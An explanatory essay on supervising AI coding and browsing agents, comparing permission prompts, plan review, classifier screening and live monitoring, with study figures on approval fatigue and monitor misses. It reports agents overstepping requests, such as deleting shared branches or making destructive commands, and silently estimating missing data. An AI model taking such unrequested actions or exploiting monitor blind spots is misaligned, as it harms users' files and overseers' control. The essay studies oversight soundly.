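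A typical request shows the proposed command and a few possible answers. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can approve an action once, approve that type of action for the rest of the session, refuse, or tell the agent what to do instead (OpenAI, 2026). Some designs offer fewer choices. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that operates a web browser and accepts only approval or refusal. Four of the 12 people who tried it wanted a third option.

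### One deletion request

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to clear out old build files, and the agent proposes `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`, which deletes everything in the folder whose name is stored in the variable BUILD_DIR. If the variable is empty, the command attempts to delete everything on the disk. A user who only glances at it will probably take it for a routine clean-up.

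Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's manual, sets out what happens next for a user at the terminal:

1. Before the command runs, Claude Code checks whether it would delete a "critical path", such as the home directory, the project folder or the top level of the disk. This command counts because the variable might be empty.
2. The user sees the command and the reason for the warning. A standing permission to delete files doesn't cover it.
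3. If the agent is in a mode that skips routine requests, a two-minute countdown starts. Pressing any key stops it.
4. If the user approves, the command runs. If the user refuses or the countdown ends, it doesn't, and the agent can try a safer version, such as one with the folder's full name.
5. After three unanswered countdowns, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind without asking, until the user sends a new message.

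No response therefore counts as a refusal. That is a sensible default for a deletion, because a needless refusal means the agent has to do a rewrite, while a wrong deletion may be permanent. The countdown also keeps an agent left running overnight from waiting until morning.

According to an earlier version of Anthropic's manual *Choose a permission mode*, screening software decided whether to allow certain deletions in the mode that skips routine requests. Anthropic has since returned that decision to the user, even while removing most other requests. But the check covers only two deletion commands and a short list of locations. Other deletions are handled according to how the user has chosen to supervise the agent.

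### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Design | What the operator reviews | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before each action | Every command or file change not already allowed | The agent waits |
| Plan review | A list of steps, before work starts | Work does not begin |
| Automatic screening | The few actions that software will not pass | Most actions go ahead, and blocked ones do not |
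| Watching and interrupting | Whatever the operator happens to look at | Everything goes ahead |

By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls this safe but notes that it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. OpenAI's Codex reduces the number of requests with a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. A separate approval policy determines when the agent must ask, for instance before it uses the network.

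In a plan review, the operator makes one larger decision. In plan mode, Claude Code reads the files and writes a plan, and it normally changes nothing until the user accepts the plan. The user can send the plan back, or accept it and either approve later edits one at a time or leave them to screening software. Magentic-UI shows its plan as a list of steps that the user can edit, and people in the Microsoft study mostly edited it to add their own preferences. A plan shows what the work is for, which is hard to tell from a single command, but it can't cover problems that the agent discovers later.

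Automatic screening is now the usual starting mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it works:

1. Rules set by the user or the organisation settle some actions immediately.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, because the user can check the edits afterwards.
3. A second AI model, the classifier, reviews everything else. A fast first pass leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.
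4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic found that including them made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. By contrast, designers of interfaces for people have mostly tried adding explanations to help operators find mistakes.

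*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex. In an illustration from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The screening software approved 713 of them and rejected seven. The agent found another way forward in four of the rejected cases, and the other three reached the user. Some decisions still bypass the screening software. OpenAI says that when Codex operates a computer, its requests to use an app go directly to the user.

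The fourth design relies on the operator to notice trouble. Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser live, and the user can pause the agent or take over at any moment. But most people want an agent so they can do something else, and one participant in the Microsoft study said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on how people answer these requests.

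| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active command-line users who had created a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permission checks turned off | 25% |

Anthropic reports that 5% of the rules allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed whole programming languages, which has much the same effect.

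If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic takes the much higher rejection rate for plans as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a small change.

Anthropic also studied how supervision changes with experience in a February 2026 report. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people who have completed about 750 sessions, the share exceeds 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn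 is one stretch of work after a user's message.

Experienced users therefore seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. This shift may explain part of the rise in interruptions, because someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. The report, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may just have been changing the settings to suit themselves. People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

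Agents also stop on their own. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reposted by CFA UK, reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. gu-log reports that among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less because there was less to correct. These figures don't measure how many wrong actions people let through.

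### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure that, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one, which would not really run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

Of the people shown a dangerous command, 143, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's screening software blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The nurses similarly responded more slowly after a run of alarms that needed no action.

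The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software let through. Adding manual review of every request to the software's screening would therefore have raised the total caught in this test from 937 to 943, while interrupting the person at every request.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. People are probably more careful with their own files. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, because the stakes did not change during a session. However, testers who saw many requests may have differed from the others.

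Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because people choose their own mode, and those who approve each action by hand may be doing riskier work. It also covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening.

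Trębacz and colleagues argue more broadly against frequent approval requests. Users who tire of them may turn off all the limits, write rules that allow far too much, or approve commands they don't understand. A strict approval rule can therefore lead to less protection in practice. This fits Anthropic's finding that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

### What screening misses

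The best evidence against relying on screening is that Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent at the company had gone too far, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so attentive people had caught some of them at the time. Anthropic says that screening is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully check every action.

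In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier is meant to treat vague requests strictly. In one incident, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Anthropic says the classifier would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

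A person who sees that request has a great advantage over any classifier, because they know what they meant. But they have to read the request to use that advantage, and the study of paid testers suggests that people often don't read it.

Designing the classifier also means choosing between fewer misses and fewer false alarms. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of the real cases and blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second pass raised misses to 17% and cut false blocks to 0.4%. The next table shows the average results for 10,000 actions if one in 1,000 were harmful, a rate invented for illustration.

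| | First pass only | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 9,990 | 849 | 40 |

The second pass avoids about 809 needless blocks but results in one more missed action. This is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block usually makes the agent retry once, so a miss that destroys a customer database could easily exceed that threshold. Stricter screening would make sense for an agent with access to such a database, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

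Even with both passes, only about eight of every 48 blocks in this example would be justified. Operators would soon stop paying attention to an alarm that was wrong this often, but the error rate is tolerable here because the agent handles most of the false alarms.

The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how much work agents do. In the study of paid testers, the screening software missed 11% of the dangerous commands and people missed 86%, so an agent screened by software could attempt almost eight times as many before the same number got through. But software screening also encourages people to run agents for longer and on larger tasks, which will use up some of that margin.

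Neither company presents screening as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's screening caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. OpenAI also logs users' instructions, approval decisions and the results of actions. When a security alert involves Codex, another AI agent examines these logs and passes its analysis to the security team. The analysis can show why something went wrong, but it may come too late to recover a deleted file.

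Researchers have not shown how well people judge the few requests that remain after screening. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones. If operators saw three requests a day instead of 300, they might read each one properly, or they might stop watching for requests. Researchers could test this by planting the same command after a long quiet period and comparing the results.

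### Mistakes that approval requests don't cover

Permission requests and screening both focus on actions that could do lasting harm. Magentic-UI's developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Actions that are always irreversible need the user's approval, those that never are go ahead without it, and an AI model decides which of the others to show the user. But an agent can still reach a wrong answer through a series of harmless steps.

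Mozannar and colleagues gave 12 people familiar with AI agents three tasks to run at once: order a pizza, list the tuna appetisers on a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Participants gave the system a good usability score of 74.58 out of 100. Half thought it didn't need their approval to add an item to a shopping cart, but two wanted more approvals than were strictly necessary.

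*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the attempts that finished in the same sessions, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people realised that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, one of them by happening to be watching at that moment.

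In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log, much as the operators at Three Mile Island trusted their valve light.

People who felt in control did not always check the agent's work. One participant felt confident running several tasks in the background because the system seemed to have many safeguards. The same participant noticed that the agent was getting aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

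In a second study, the researchers tried to make the agent's work easier to review. Twelve people judged finished answers using a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist of requirements and assumptions. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

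The third study was a fairer test. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with Magentic-UI's original display and four with a new one that linked the checklist to the agent's detailed record. Half the answers were wrong. The paper's averages imply how many wrong answers participants recognised.

| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
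| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people recognise errors faster, but not more of them. Their accuracy improved slightly, entirely because they rejected fewer right answers, as also happened in one of the Western Australian experiments on uncrewed vehicles.

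The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning. With the new display, that difference disappeared. The researchers suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed, because the display ticked a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. The study was small, and the effect on confidence could be much smaller than it appears. The agents also used older AI models. Newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but operators may then check less often.

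A question at the right moment might work better than a more detailed record. Participants in the first study complained about some permission requests, but several wanted the agent to ask more about what they meant, preferably grouping its questions into one interruption. Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with software simulating the user. When the simulated user had extra information about the task, the completion rate rose from 30% to 52%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of the gain came from the simulated user's advice on the plan and from answers it supplied when the agent had none.

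An agent should be able to request permission less often without also asking fewer clarifying questions, but Claude Code's automatic mode currently reduces both to some extent. It encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop for clarification, unless the user's instructions call for stopping. In the aquarium task, the agent could have asked, "I can't find the youth price. Should I estimate it?" The participants would then have known the price was missing before they saw a finished answer.
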